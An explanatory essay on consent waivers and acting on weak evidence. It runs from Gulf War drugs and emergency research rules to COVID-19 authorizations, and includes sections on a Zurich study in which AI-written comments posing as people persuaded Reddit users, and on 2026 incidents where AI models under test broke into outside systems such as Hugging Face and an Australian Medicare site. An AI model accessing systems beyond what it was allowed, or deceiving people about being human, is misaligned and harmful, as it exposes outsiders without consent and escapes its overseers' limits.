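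In April 1947 the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), Carroll Wilson, issued a letter setting rules for future experiments. The treatment had to have some prospect of helping the patient, and at least two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood and was willing. A second letter that November called for written informed consent. All 17 plutonium injections given before the first letter broke both of its rules. Wilson's letters also allowed the AEC to declassify older experiments only if they had met the new conditions. The better standard therefore gave the AEC a reason to hide the earlier violations. The main scientific report on the injections was not available to the public until 1971, although the government based its plutonium safety procedures on it.

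The rules did not immediately stop the injections either. Researchers gave the last one in July 1947, three months after Wilson's first letter, to a man who could not have benefited from it. According to a note in his chart, someone had explained that the injection was experimental and he had agreed to it. This was better than how earlier patients had been treated, but because the program was secret, hardly anyone outside it could check whether the rules were working.

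### The Gulf War waiver

The military's request to waive consent in the Gulf War was much more open, and a civilian agency had to approve it. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American commanders feared it would use chemical or biological weapons in any war to drive it out. They wanted to give troops pyridostigmine bromide, a tablet taken before a nerve gas attack to make the antidotes work better, and botulinum toxoid, a vaccine against the toxin that causes botulism. The FDA had not approved either product for these uses, so both were legally investigational and normally required informed consent.

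GulfLINK's *The History of the Interim Rule*, a study by the research organization RAND, describes the Pentagon's request for relief from the consent requirement, starting with the first meetings. The Pentagon could have argued that drug law did not apply to battlefield defense, but it decided to act only with the FDA's agreement and made the request on August 30.

A 1972 law also barred the Pentagon from spending money on research on people who had not consented. Its lawyers concluded that the law did not apply, because the Pentagon was giving the drugs to protect troops, not to learn anything. They said Congress had been thinking of abuses such as the Alabama syphilis study, in which government doctors left Black men untreated.

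On October 30 Enrique Mendez, the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, sent the formal request. "Military combat is different," he wrote. He argued that a soldier who refused protection against nerve gas might die, endanger his unit and wreck the mission. A commander could not excuse the soldier from battle, he said, and it would be wrong to send him in unprotected. Mendez proposed that the FDA's commissioner decide each case, so that someone outside the military would review it.

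The FDA issued its interim rule on December 21, 1990, and put it into effect at once. The commissioner could now find that consent was "not feasible" in a particular military operation involving combat or an immediate threat of it. The military had to:

- request each waiver in writing and justify it
- show that an ethics board had approved the use of the drug without consent
- show that no satisfactory alternative existed
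- show that withholding the drug would be against the soldiers' own interests

A waiver lasted for at most a year, and ended sooner if the operation did.

Mendez asked for waivers for both products a week later. FDA reviewers noted that all the evidence that pyridostigmine worked against nerve gas came from animals, since testing it by gassing people would be unethical. They also objected that the military's instructions implied it had worked in human studies, and the Pentagon supplied a corrected information sheet. The commissioner, David Kessler, signed both waivers on January 8, 1991. Iraq's deadline to withdraw came a week later, and the fighting began almost immediately.

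The urgency was therefore real, but it does not fully excuse the way the FDA made the rule. At the August meeting, officials had said there was no time to publish a proposal and invite comments first. They then took sixteen weeks to finish the rule and gave the public 30 days to comment once it was in force. The comment period would have fit within those sixteen weeks. Officials did not know in August how long they would have, which is a fair defense of their original decision but a weaker defense of their failure to reconsider it as the weeks passed.

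Mendez's argument for making soldiers take a drug has some force. A soldier disabled by gas endangers others, much as a person with an infectious disease does, and armies already order soldiers to accept some medical care. But the argument gives no reason to hide from soldiers that the drug is experimental. According to Government Executive's *Gulf War Drug Experiment* (1996), a Pentagon spokesman said the military had made a "conscious decision" not to tell the troops because it feared alerting Iraq to American defenses.

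An anonymous soldier and his wife sued. In *Doe v. Sullivan*, Judge Stanley Harris ruled on January 31, 1991 that using the drugs without consent was a military decision that courts should not second-guess. He said he would have rejected the claim anyway, because using the drugs to protect troops was not "research" in the ordinary sense. That July an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the rule but rejected Harris's main reason. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the case asked only whether a civilian agency had followed the law, which courts could decide. The war was over, but the rule was still in force and the same dispute could return. She thought the best time to consider it was "after the battle fire is extinguished and before it is rekindled." The decision established that judges could review such waivers, but it came too late to help anyone who had objected to the drugs during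 the war.

More than 250,000 service members took pyridostigmine. A survey of one corps of 41,650 soldiers found that individuals had taken from one to 21 tablets, and that about half had noticed side effects, mostly mild. Record-keeping was generally "quite poor," according to GulfLINK. Commanders in the Gulf eventually made the botulinum vaccine voluntary, which suggests that asking soldiers for consent to that vaccine had been feasible from the start.

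Many veterans later fell ill, and the missing records of who took what made it harder to settle whether the two products were a cause. RAND's researchers wrote in the 1990s that the data did not support a link, whereas a federal advisory committee concluded in 2008 that the tablets were one cause of the illness. Sidney Wolfe of the advocacy group Public Citizen accused the Pentagon of having "flagrantly violated" its agreements with the FDA, in his *Statement on Petition to Repeal DOD/FDA Regulation*. Wolfe was not neutral, since Public Citizen had represented the plaintiffs in *Doe v. Sullivan*. But the FDA revoked the 1990 rule in 1999, and its reasons included its own evaluation of the military's conduct in the war.

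In 1998 Congress passed a law, now section 1107(f) of Title 10 of the US Code, that lets only the president waive a service member's consent to an unapproved drug in a particular military operation. The defense secretary has to request the waiver, and the president has to make the decision in writing. The law made one elected official answerable for a decision that the 1990 rule had left to a drug regulator under pressure from the Pentagon. No president appears to have granted such a waiver.

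In October 2004 a federal judge ruled that the military's compulsory anthrax vaccinations were illegal without consent or a presidential waiver, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*. The judge also sent the FDA's approval of the vaccine back for reconsideration. In 2005 the FDA reaffirmed that the vaccine was safe and effective against inhaled anthrax, and the military later made it compulsory again. The law requires consent or a waiver only for unapproved uses, so the military can still require a vaccine without consent once a regulator has approved it for that use.

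### The 1996 rule on emergency research

In 1996 the FDA wrote a different exception for civilian medicine, 21 CFR 50.24. It applies to patients with life-threatening conditions, such as cardiac arrest or severe bleeding, who cannot consent and need treatment before anyone can reach their family. Without research on such patients, doctors would keep treating them with methods nobody had properly tested. The rule lets an ethics committee approve a trial without consent, provided that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the patient might benefit directly, and the trial could not practicably be done with consent.

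Both exceptions used the phrase "not feasible," one for people in cardiac arrest, who cannot refuse, and the other for soldiers in Saudi Arabia, who could have. The Pentagon wanted the waiver because some soldiers might refuse.

| | 1990 military rule | 1996 emergency research rule |
|---|---|---|
| Why nobody asks for consent | Refusal could endanger the soldier, the unit and the mission | The patient cannot answer and treatment cannot wait |
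| Who hears about it beforehand | The FDA and a military ethics board | Local communities, through consultation and public disclosure |
| Who watches the results | The military, which reports to the FDA | An independent data monitoring committee |
| What happens afterwards | The waiver ends within a year | Researchers tell the patient or family as soon as they can, let them withdraw, and publish the results |

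The 1996 rule has allowed useful research. Robert Silbergleit and colleagues ran a trial of 893 patients with prolonged seizures, who could not give consent during the seizure. They compared an injection into the muscle, which paramedics can give quickly, with the usual drip into a vein. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012 that seizures had stopped without further treatment before arrival at the hospital in 73% of patients assigned to the injection and 63% of those assigned to the drip.

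The rule has not prevented every dispute. In the mid-2000s Northfield Laboratories tested a blood substitute called PolyHeme in a trial of about 700 badly injured patients. Ambulances carried no blood, so PolyHeme might well have been better there than the usual salt solution. But the trial continued for up to twelve hours after the injury, when many patients were in hospitals that had real blood. The bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson publicly objected in 2006 that the exception could not cover the hospital stage, because a satisfactory treatment was available there. Community consultation had not stopped the trial, but public disclosure gave outsiders enough information to challenge it while it was running. About 13% of the patients who received PolyHeme died within 30 days, against about 10% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

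### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on users of Reddit, a discussion site, without a medical emergency to cite as justification. They chose r/changemyview, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. For about four months from November 2024, the researchers used AI to write more than a thousand comments there and posted them as if they came from ordinary people. Some were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counselor. For some replies, the researchers first used a second AI model to guess the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, so that they could tailor the argument to that person.

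The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told users in April. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments and apologized. They defended the study, citing "the high societal importance of this topic," and argued that a realistic test of AI persuasion needed participants who did not know about it.

The researchers appealed to importance and the needs of measurement, and did not claim that there was no time to ask. Their reasoning still resembles emergency framing, because they treated the size of a danger as permission to break a rule. Asking each user beforehand could have spoiled the result, since people who know that an AI is arguing with them may respond differently. But even without asking each user, the researchers could have followed the model of the 1996 rule by consulting the moderators in advance and arranging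 independent monitoring. The moderators would probably have refused, which is presumably one reason the researchers did not ask them.

The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using old posts from the same forum, by having models write replies and human testers rate them. That method deceives nobody, though it does not measure whether the replies change minds in a real argument. A university ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and given them non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

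### AI tests that reached outsiders

The Zurich researchers deliberately chose people to experiment on. In several incidents in 2026, AI companies involved outsiders without planning to, when models under test or in internal use reached those people's computer systems.

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had done it during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI later added that the models had also used four accounts on other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that one of the other victims was a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

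OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations in six of those runs, or about one run in 23,500. In the most serious case, the model obtained several hundred rows of real data. Large AI companies run so many tests that even a rate this low can lead to repeated incidents.

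In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent had been asked to research medical spending, not to take part in a hacking test. On June 19 it got into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. In September, while the investigation was still under way, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

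| Who was affected | Which protections were off or missing | Stated reason | When the victims learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and users of other services | Filters against dangerous hacking and other safeguards used on public models | To measure the models' full hacking ability | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself in mid-July; OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21 |
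| Three organizations reached in Anthropic's tests | Filters and monitoring used on public models; the test was also connected to the internet | Measurement for the first; a mistake for the second | Anthropic sent notices on July 27, but had not reached one of the three by July 30 |
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare website | Safeguards typical of public models | OpenAI said its models had acted in ways it did not intend | OpenAI emailed on September 10 |

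The measurement argument has merit. Testing a model with its safeguards on shows a company how well the safeguards work, but not what the model could do if somebody removed them. Regulators and the public also have good reasons to want to know that. But as Anthropic acknowledged, a test without safeguards is safe only if the model cannot get out of the test environment. Anthropic thought its environment had no internet connection, but it did have one because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests. Anthropic wrote that checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran could have revealed the problem sooner.

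Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to descriptions of the Hugging Face breach as the act of an AI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A monitoring tool also alerted people at OpenAI on June 27, more than two weeks before Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

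When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with other companies' leading commercial models, the models' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an openly available model that they could run themselves.

These cases show that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed outsiders without their consent, but do not by themselves show that the companies did so because they were in a hurry. The stated reasons for running without protections were measurement or error. OpenAI's description of the error in the Medicare case does not explain why the agent lacked the usual safeguards. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, said that running models with "cyber safeguards off" and too little testing was potentially a factor in some of the incidents, but Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, noted that he did not point to a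 specific case. One hint that speed may have mattered is OpenAI's statement after the Hugging Face breach that it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity." A wish for speed could have been a reason not to have such controls earlier, but that is only an outsider's inference.

The delays in telling the victims are easier to judge, because measurement cannot explain them. Anthropic identified its three incidents on July 24 and sent notices three days later, but the earliest had happened in April, and the two organizations it reached had not noticed anything. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by August 12 but took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It then wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts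 rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long." It dates the breach to July 18, but the tabled documents and Albanese's transcript both put it in June.

Each delay arose partly because the company had not yet found the breach. Monitoring therefore matters for consent, because people exposed without their agreement can at least protect themselves afterwards, by changing passwords or closing a website, but only once somebody tells them. The 1996 rule requires researchers to inform patients or their families at the earliest feasible opportunity. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the AI transparency laws US legislators had passed by September 2026 imposed no comparable duty for these incidents. OpenAI was then preparing a voluntary system for reporting such incidents, but Johnston thought it would not be enough.

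### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

European law is broader, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers these tests. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the exclusion exempted such tests from the law.

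One reply to those lawyers is that the Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from the models' development as well as from their sale and use, a duty that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Another is that some of the models may already have been on the market. OpenAI described only one of the models named in the Hugging Face incident as pre-release, and the exclusion may not cover a new test of a model already on sale.

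The dispute is also about what counts as a test. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions," and the models did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as testing that a developer intends to do outside a laboratory or simulation, and both companies say they meant their hacking tests to stay inside one. A company that plans a real-world test of what the Act calls a high-risk system generally needs informed consent from the people taking part. If the lawyers are right, a company whose laboratory test reaches the real world by mistake would have no duty under the Act to the people exposed to it, though other laws, such as those on data protection and computer crime, would still apply.

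In 1990 the Pentagon's lawyers avoided a consent rule by arguing that giving soldiers unapproved drugs was not research, while the argument for exempting the AI companies is that their tests were research. People can lose a protection under either label, and in both cases those exposed had no say in which one applied.

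## Acting on weak evidence

In 2004 Congress created the emergency use authorization, a standing procedure that can cover products with as little human evidence as pyridostigmine had in the Gulf War. The FDA issued the first one in January 2005 so that the military could offer troops the anthrax vaccine, which a judge had recently barred it from requiring. The agency used the same procedure for COVID-19 in 2020.

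Accepting weaker evidence can be reasonable in an emergency. If a disease is killing a quarter of the patients hospitalized with it and no treatment exists, a drug with a modest chance of working and few side effects may be worth trying. But giving the drug outside a trial can keep the evidence weak, because doctors learn little from those patients and may then have too few left for a trial.

### The legal test

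The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets out four conditions that apply once the health secretary has made the necessary declaration. They cover the disease, the product's effectiveness, its risks and the alternatives.

| | Emergency use authorization | Full approval of a new drug |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Serious or life-threatening | Any |
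| Effectiveness | It is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective" | Substantial evidence that the drug is effective |
| Evidence | Everything available, including laboratory and animal data; controlled trials "if available" | Adequate and well-controlled trials, traditionally at least two |
| Risk | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks | Adequate tests show the drug is safe for its intended use |
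| Alternatives | None that is adequate, approved and available | No such condition |
| Duration | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes the authorization | Indefinite, unless the FDA withdraws approval |

The words "if available" matter most because they let the FDA authorize a drug that nobody has tested in a controlled trial. The test is also flexible. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) counted more than 400 COVID-19 authorizations by March 8, 2021. These covered products as different as ventilators, antibody tests and vaccines, and the evidence behind them varied just as much. The FDA can ask for more than the minimum, as it did when it required large trials of COVID-19 vaccines.

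The law lets regulators make a product available while researchers continue to gather evidence about it. The FDA's guidance encourages manufacturers to propose controlled trials that would run during the emergency, either alongside an authorization or instead of one.

### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine received its authorization eight days after a journal published the study that made it famous, and lost it 79 days later.

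Philippe Gautret, Didier Raoult and colleagues in Marseille submitted that study on March 16, 2020, and it appeared on March 20. It compared 20 patients who took the drug, some of them with the antibiotic azithromycin, with 16 who did not. After six days, the treated patients were less likely to have detectable virus. But the researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random. According to Portside's *Infamous Paper That Popularized Unproven COVID-19 Treatment Finally Retracted*, they also dropped six of the 26 patients who started the drug, including one who died and three who went to intensive care.

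On March 28 the FDA (2020) authorized the use of hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, from the national stockpile. It noted that several countries already recommended them based on "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data," meaning laboratory tests on cells and reports on small groups of patients. The FDA tried to protect research by limiting the authorization to hospital patients who could not join a trial. It did less to ensure that anyone learned from those patients. Hospitals had to report side effects but had to record how patients fared only "as feasible."

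The agency faced political pressure as well as urgency, as President Trump was publicly promoting the drug. In a whistleblower complaint that May, Rick Bright, the official who formally requested the authorization, said that his superiors had wanted to make the drugs available much more widely and that he had supported a limited authorization as a compromise.

Many doctors prescribed hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 before the authorization. They could do so legally because the drug was already approved for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues (2024) report in *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* that almost half of the American hospital patients in one dataset received it in March 2020. The authorization came three days before the end of that month, so it cannot have caused most of this use. By May the share had fallen to about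 7%, although the authorization was still in force.

The FDA (2020) revoked the authorization on June 15. By then a randomized trial of 150 patients had found that the drug did not clear the virus faster, and a much larger one had found no reduction in deaths. Doctors had also reported serious heart problems in patients who took it.

One of the FDA's reasons did not depend on new trials. Early papers had argued that safe doses would produce enough of the drug in the lungs to stop the virus. The FDA's reviewers later found that those papers had wrongly compared laboratory measurements of the drug in the fluid around cells with lung figures that included drug stored inside cells. After correcting this, the reviewers calculated that the authorized doses were far too low to have an antiviral effect and that high enough doses would be toxic. They completed this review on May 15, but the FDA had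 relied on the papers in March. If the FDA had taken longer to decide, it might have caught the mistake, but the outcome might have been the same, because the reviewers accepted that the drug could still help by calming the immune system, and only trials could settle that.

The French study remained published long after the authorization it had helped to support ended. In July 2020 the journal published a review which found that the results did not "justify any conclusion at all" (Retraction Watch, 2020), but the journal left the paper in place. The publisher retracted it in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The publisher's investigators could not establish that the researchers had obtained ethical approval before recruiting patients, or that the patients had consented to azithromycin.

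### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, and it contains their antibodies. In April 2020 the FDA and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, started an expanded access program, which let seriously ill patients receive the unapproved plasma outside a trial. About 105,000 hospital patients had enrolled by late August. The program was designed to provide access, so it had no control group.

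A control group would not have had to be large. Suppose that 25% of patients die with ordinary care and that a treatment would reduce this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090 patients.

The two groups together would have needed about 2,200 people, or 2% of those who enrolled. Half of the 2,200 would have gone without plasma, and nobody yet knew whether plasma was better than ordinary care.

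The program had no control group, so its investigators compared patients who had received plasma rich in antibodies with patients who had received plasma containing few. Within seven days, 8.9% of the first group and 13.7% of the second had died. This is useful evidence, but it cannot show how either group would have done without plasma. If plasma with few antibodies did some harm, for example by overloading the circulation with fluid, plasma rich in antibodies could be linked to fewer deaths without helping anyone.

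The FDA authorized plasma for COVID-19 on August 23, 2020. At the announcement, its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that plasma would have saved 35 of 100 people sick with the disease. He overstated the benefit about sevenfold. A drop in the death rate from 13.7% to 8.9% is a relative reduction of 35%, but it amounts to about five people in 100. Those rates also came from patients given two different kinds of plasma, so they don't show how plasma compares with no plasma. Hahn said the next day that the criticism was "entirely justified" and that he should have described the reduction as relative.

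People often confuse relative with absolute risk, even outside emergencies. Politics may also have affected the announcement. The day before, Trump had accused FDA officials of delaying treatments and vaccines until after the November election.

Researchers running randomized trials of plasma in the United States had trouble finding participants, partly because patients could be sure of getting plasma if they stayed out of a trial. The clearest evidence on hospital patients came from Britain's large RECOVERY trial, which reported in January 2021 that plasma did not appear to reduce deaths. Glasziou and colleagues found that about 30% of American hospital patients were getting plasma in November 2020 and about 20% still were in March 2021.

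Plasma may nevertheless have helped some people. Franchini, Mengoli and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Study Design Foibles in Randomized Controlled Trials on Convalescent Plasma*, note that trials in hospital patients reached conflicting results, perhaps because they gave plasma at different times and doses or enrolled too few people. In a small Argentine trial, 16% of older people who received antibody-rich plasma within three days of their first symptoms developed severe disease, against 31% of those who received a placebo. The American program had mostly treated people who were already very ill, and a control group might have shown months earlier that these were the wrong patients to treat.

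### How many trials could give an answer

Plasma and hydroxychloroquine received unusual attention, but many less famous treatments fared no better. In January 2021 Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's acting commissioner, described a count of COVID-19 treatment trials that she and her colleague Kevin Bugin had made (National Academies, *Opportunities for Transformation*, 2022). Researchers had started more than 500 small treatment trials in the United States, many without randomization. Only about 5% of the trial arms (groups of patients within a trial) had enough patients to produce results that regulators or writers of treatment guidelines could use.

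Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, examined 500 trials from the first half of 2020. They checked whether each trial repeated an earlier one, whether its design was sound and whether it could recruit its patients. Of the 194 trials they could judge on all three questions, 29.9% passed. That is much higher than 5%, but they did not check whether each trial had planned for enough patients. The median trial planned to enroll 180, and a trial of that size would detect a fall in deaths from 25% to 20% only about one time in eight.

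Their standard was too strict in requiring that neither patients nor doctors know who was getting the treatment. That rule would have excluded RECOVERY, probably the most useful treatment trial of the pandemic. The share of trials that were informative depends on the definition, but it is low by either count.

Fretheim (2021), in *COVID-19*, defends small trials. He argues that for many public health measures, such as face masks, the choice is between a trial that is too small and no trial, and that reviewers can later combine the small ones. This is a good argument for masks but a weaker one for drugs, because researchers could have put their patients into one large trial from the start. Combining trials afterwards is also difficult when each has measured something different. Hutchinson and colleagues found 63 trials that differed from an earlier trial only in the main outcome they measured.

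According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022), small early trials had, with some exceptions, depleted the supply of patients and trial staff by the time larger, better-designed trials were starting.

Urgency was not the only cause. Woodcock called the failure "the expected outcome of the system that we have," and Hutchinson and colleagues think the pandemic probably amplified existing weaknesses. American hospitals were already running small, competing trials before 2020. The emergency led to many more of them and made their results matter more.

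Weak evidence can also stop good research. On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,000 COVID-19 patients which reported that those who took hydroxychloroquine died more often. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder co-wrote the study. Three days later, the World Health Organization (WHO) paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its own randomized trial. Outside researchers then noticed that the study included more COVID-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. Surgisphere would not give its full data to independent auditors, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper on June 4. The same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere's data.

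WHO had restarted its trial on June 3, after a nine-day pause. Urgency may explain why reviewers approved the paper so quickly, but journals seldom asked to see raw data before the pandemic either.

### Ebola and the case for early access

London and Kimmelman traced some of the poor research on COVID-19 to a lingering belief that large randomized trials may be neither feasible nor ethical in a crisis. Doctors and researchers had argued about this during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people.

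The case for early access to experimental treatments was strong in the West African Ebola outbreak, where about 70% of patients in some places were dying and there was no proven treatment. In August 2014 a WHO panel agreed that it was ethical to offer untested treatments. That October, Clement Adebamowo and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* against insisting on randomized trials. They thought a doctor could not in good conscience randomly assign a patient to ordinary care when that meant probable death. They wanted researchers to give promising drugs to everyone in a study and look for a large improvement. Edward Cox and two colleagues at the FDA replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a new drug might do harm, and that without a control group nobody could separate its effect from that of better nursing and fluids.

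A French-led team in Guinea tried the first approach with favipiravir, an antiviral drug. They gave it to all 126 patients in their study and compared the results with those of earlier patients. Of the patients who arrived with less virus in their blood, 20% died, compared with 91% of those who arrived with more. Because that gap was so wide, a small change in which patients reached the clinic could hide the effect of a useful drug or make a useless one look good, so the team could not say whether favipiravir worked.

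Another team randomly assigned 72 patients to ordinary care with or without ZMapp, a mixture of antibodies. Of the patients given ZMapp, 22% died, compared with 37% of the others. The team calculated a 91% probability that ZMapp was better, but had decided beforehand to require 97.5%. They had planned to enroll 200 people but started too late to find them, because the epidemic was ending.

In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed these studies and concluded that none of the treatment trials had definitively shown whether a drug worked. It also concluded that randomized trials would have been ethical and the quickest reliable way to find out. The first conclusion is hard to dispute, but the second does not fully answer Adebamowo and colleagues. A patient with a 70% chance of dying may reasonably care more about getting the drug than about what doctors learn from it, although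 that patient also needs the drug to work. In the next large epidemic, a randomized trial found that two newer antibody treatments saved more lives than ZMapp. Doctors would have been slower to discover this if they had already accepted ZMapp as the standard.

Researchers had ways to narrow the disagreement. *An evidence mapping and analysis of registered COVID-19 clinical trials in China* mentions that researchers considered a stepped-wedge design for an Ebola treatment trial. Every clinic eventually gets the drug, but in random order, and the clinics still waiting serve as the control group. Scarcity can also remove much of the objection to randomizing. The world's supply of ZMapp, for example, ran out in August 2014. When there is too little of a drug for everyone, a lottery is a fair way to share it, and it creates a control group without denying treatment to anyone who would otherwise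 have received it.

Early access also helped some patients during COVID-19. Glasziou and colleagues report that in the first months doctors gave dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, to roughly 25 to 30% of patients who needed oxygen. The RECOVERY trial later showed that it reduced deaths in such patients, so those doctors had been right. But doctors who prescribed hydroxychloroquine had reasoned in much the same way. Doctors also gave dexamethasone to about 10% of patients who did not need oxygen, and the trial found that it did not help them. Glasziou and colleagues estimate that the clear result saved between half a million and two million lives, because the remaining doctors then knew which patients to treat.

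The case for early access is therefore strongest when a patient is likely to die, has no good alternative and cannot join a trial. The FDA included the last two conditions in its hydroxychloroquine authorization. Those conditions were sound, but the evidence for the drug was weak.

### Ambiguous tests of biological risk

AI companies also have to act before their evidence is clear. For example, they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's (2026) post announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework, describes how those tests stopped giving clear results.

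The original 2023 policy assumed that tests could show whether a model had crossed a set level of capability. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests is only weak evidence that the risk is high, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

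A drug stays the same while researchers test it, so even a late result applies to the drug that doctors are using. A late result about an AI model applies to an older model than the one in use. A finding of danger probably applies to the newer, more capable model too, but a finding of safety provides little reassurance about it. A slow study can therefore justify adding precautions more easily than removing them, unless the company delays its next model until the study is complete.

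Anthropic treated the ambiguous evidence as a reason for caution, but not as a reason to stop releasing models. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards for the relevant models, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers, without having shown that the models needed them.

Hospitals were allowed to use hydroxychloroquine because it "may be effective," and Anthropic introduced its filters because of a possible danger. In both cases, people acted on weak evidence because the downsides seemed small. Hydroxychloroquine was an old drug with known side effects, and Anthropic says it could apply the safeguards at "reasonable costs."

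Suppose a model has probability *p* of being dangerous, and safeguards that cost *C* would prevent harm *H* if it is. The safeguards are worth having when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the tests show only that *p* is between 1% and 20%, and *C* is 0.5% of *H*, the company should apply the safeguards wherever *p* falls in that range, so it does not need a better test. If *C* is 5% of *H*, the answer depends on where *p* falls in the range, which the tests cannot show. The company then has to rely on its own judgment, and it may give too little weight to harm to others.

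Anthropic warns that the burden of safeguards may not stay reasonable for more capable models. It cites a RAND report that found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that cannot apply the safeguards has to withhold the model or go ahead with less protection, and withholding it is a far greater burden than adding a filter.

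Anthropic also found that ambiguous results weakened its case for asking others to act. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too. Uncertain results could justify a precaution inside the company, but they gave a competitor or legislator who doubted the danger little reason to adopt or require the same precaution.

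## Shortening tests and reviews

If a study takes so long that its results describe an outdated model, the obvious remedy is to speed it up. People can save time by running steps in parallel, removing idle time between them, or cutting steps. Cutting steps usually means learning less. The other two methods can save time without that loss, although both can go wrong.

Suppose a product has to pass three tests that take two, four and six months, with a three-month gap for paperwork and meetings after each of the first two.

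| Schedule | Total time | Months of testing |
|---|---|---|
| One test after another, with the gaps | 18 months | 12 |
| No gaps | 12 months | 12 |
| No gaps, and each test starts halfway through the one before | 9 months | 12 |
| No gaps or overlap, but the last test runs for three months instead of six | 9 months | 9 |

Readers who know only that the total time fell from 18 months to nine can't tell whether the company tested less. Most reports about AI companies give only the total time.

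Overlapping tests also adds risk. If the six-month test starts before the four-month test has finished, its volunteers may already have been exposed to a danger that the four-month test reveals in its last week. Removing the gaps between tests is safer than overlapping them, as long as nobody was using the gaps to think about the results.

### Operation Warp Speed

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defense departments that aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Americans outside the trials began getting vaccinated on December 14, 2020.

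GAO's audit *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the six participating companies saved time. At least half of them began testing in people before they had finished certain animal studies of safety and effectiveness. Some animal studies were still running in January 2021 for vaccines that had already reached phase 3, the large final trials. Every company that had started phase 3 by then had done so before completing phase 1, the small trials that check safety and dose. But all six first collected early safety and antibody results from a small number of people, as they normally would.

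In the clearest example of removing idle time, one company took three weeks to review phase 2 results before starting phase 3. Its officials said this might normally take six months. Much of the six months was probably waiting, since phase 2 trials usually involve a few hundred people at most. But GAO did not break down the six months, and a hurried team could also have saved time by reviewing the results less carefully.

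The companies also began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. Manufacturers normally hesitate to do this because they have to throw the doses away if the vaccine fails, but it makes a vaccine that works available months sooner. The government took on this financial risk in some cases, and by the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. A failure would have wasted public money without injuring anyone, since no doses would leave the warehouse until the FDA had seen trial results.

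Money could not remove every delay. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, far short of the goal. One factory waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

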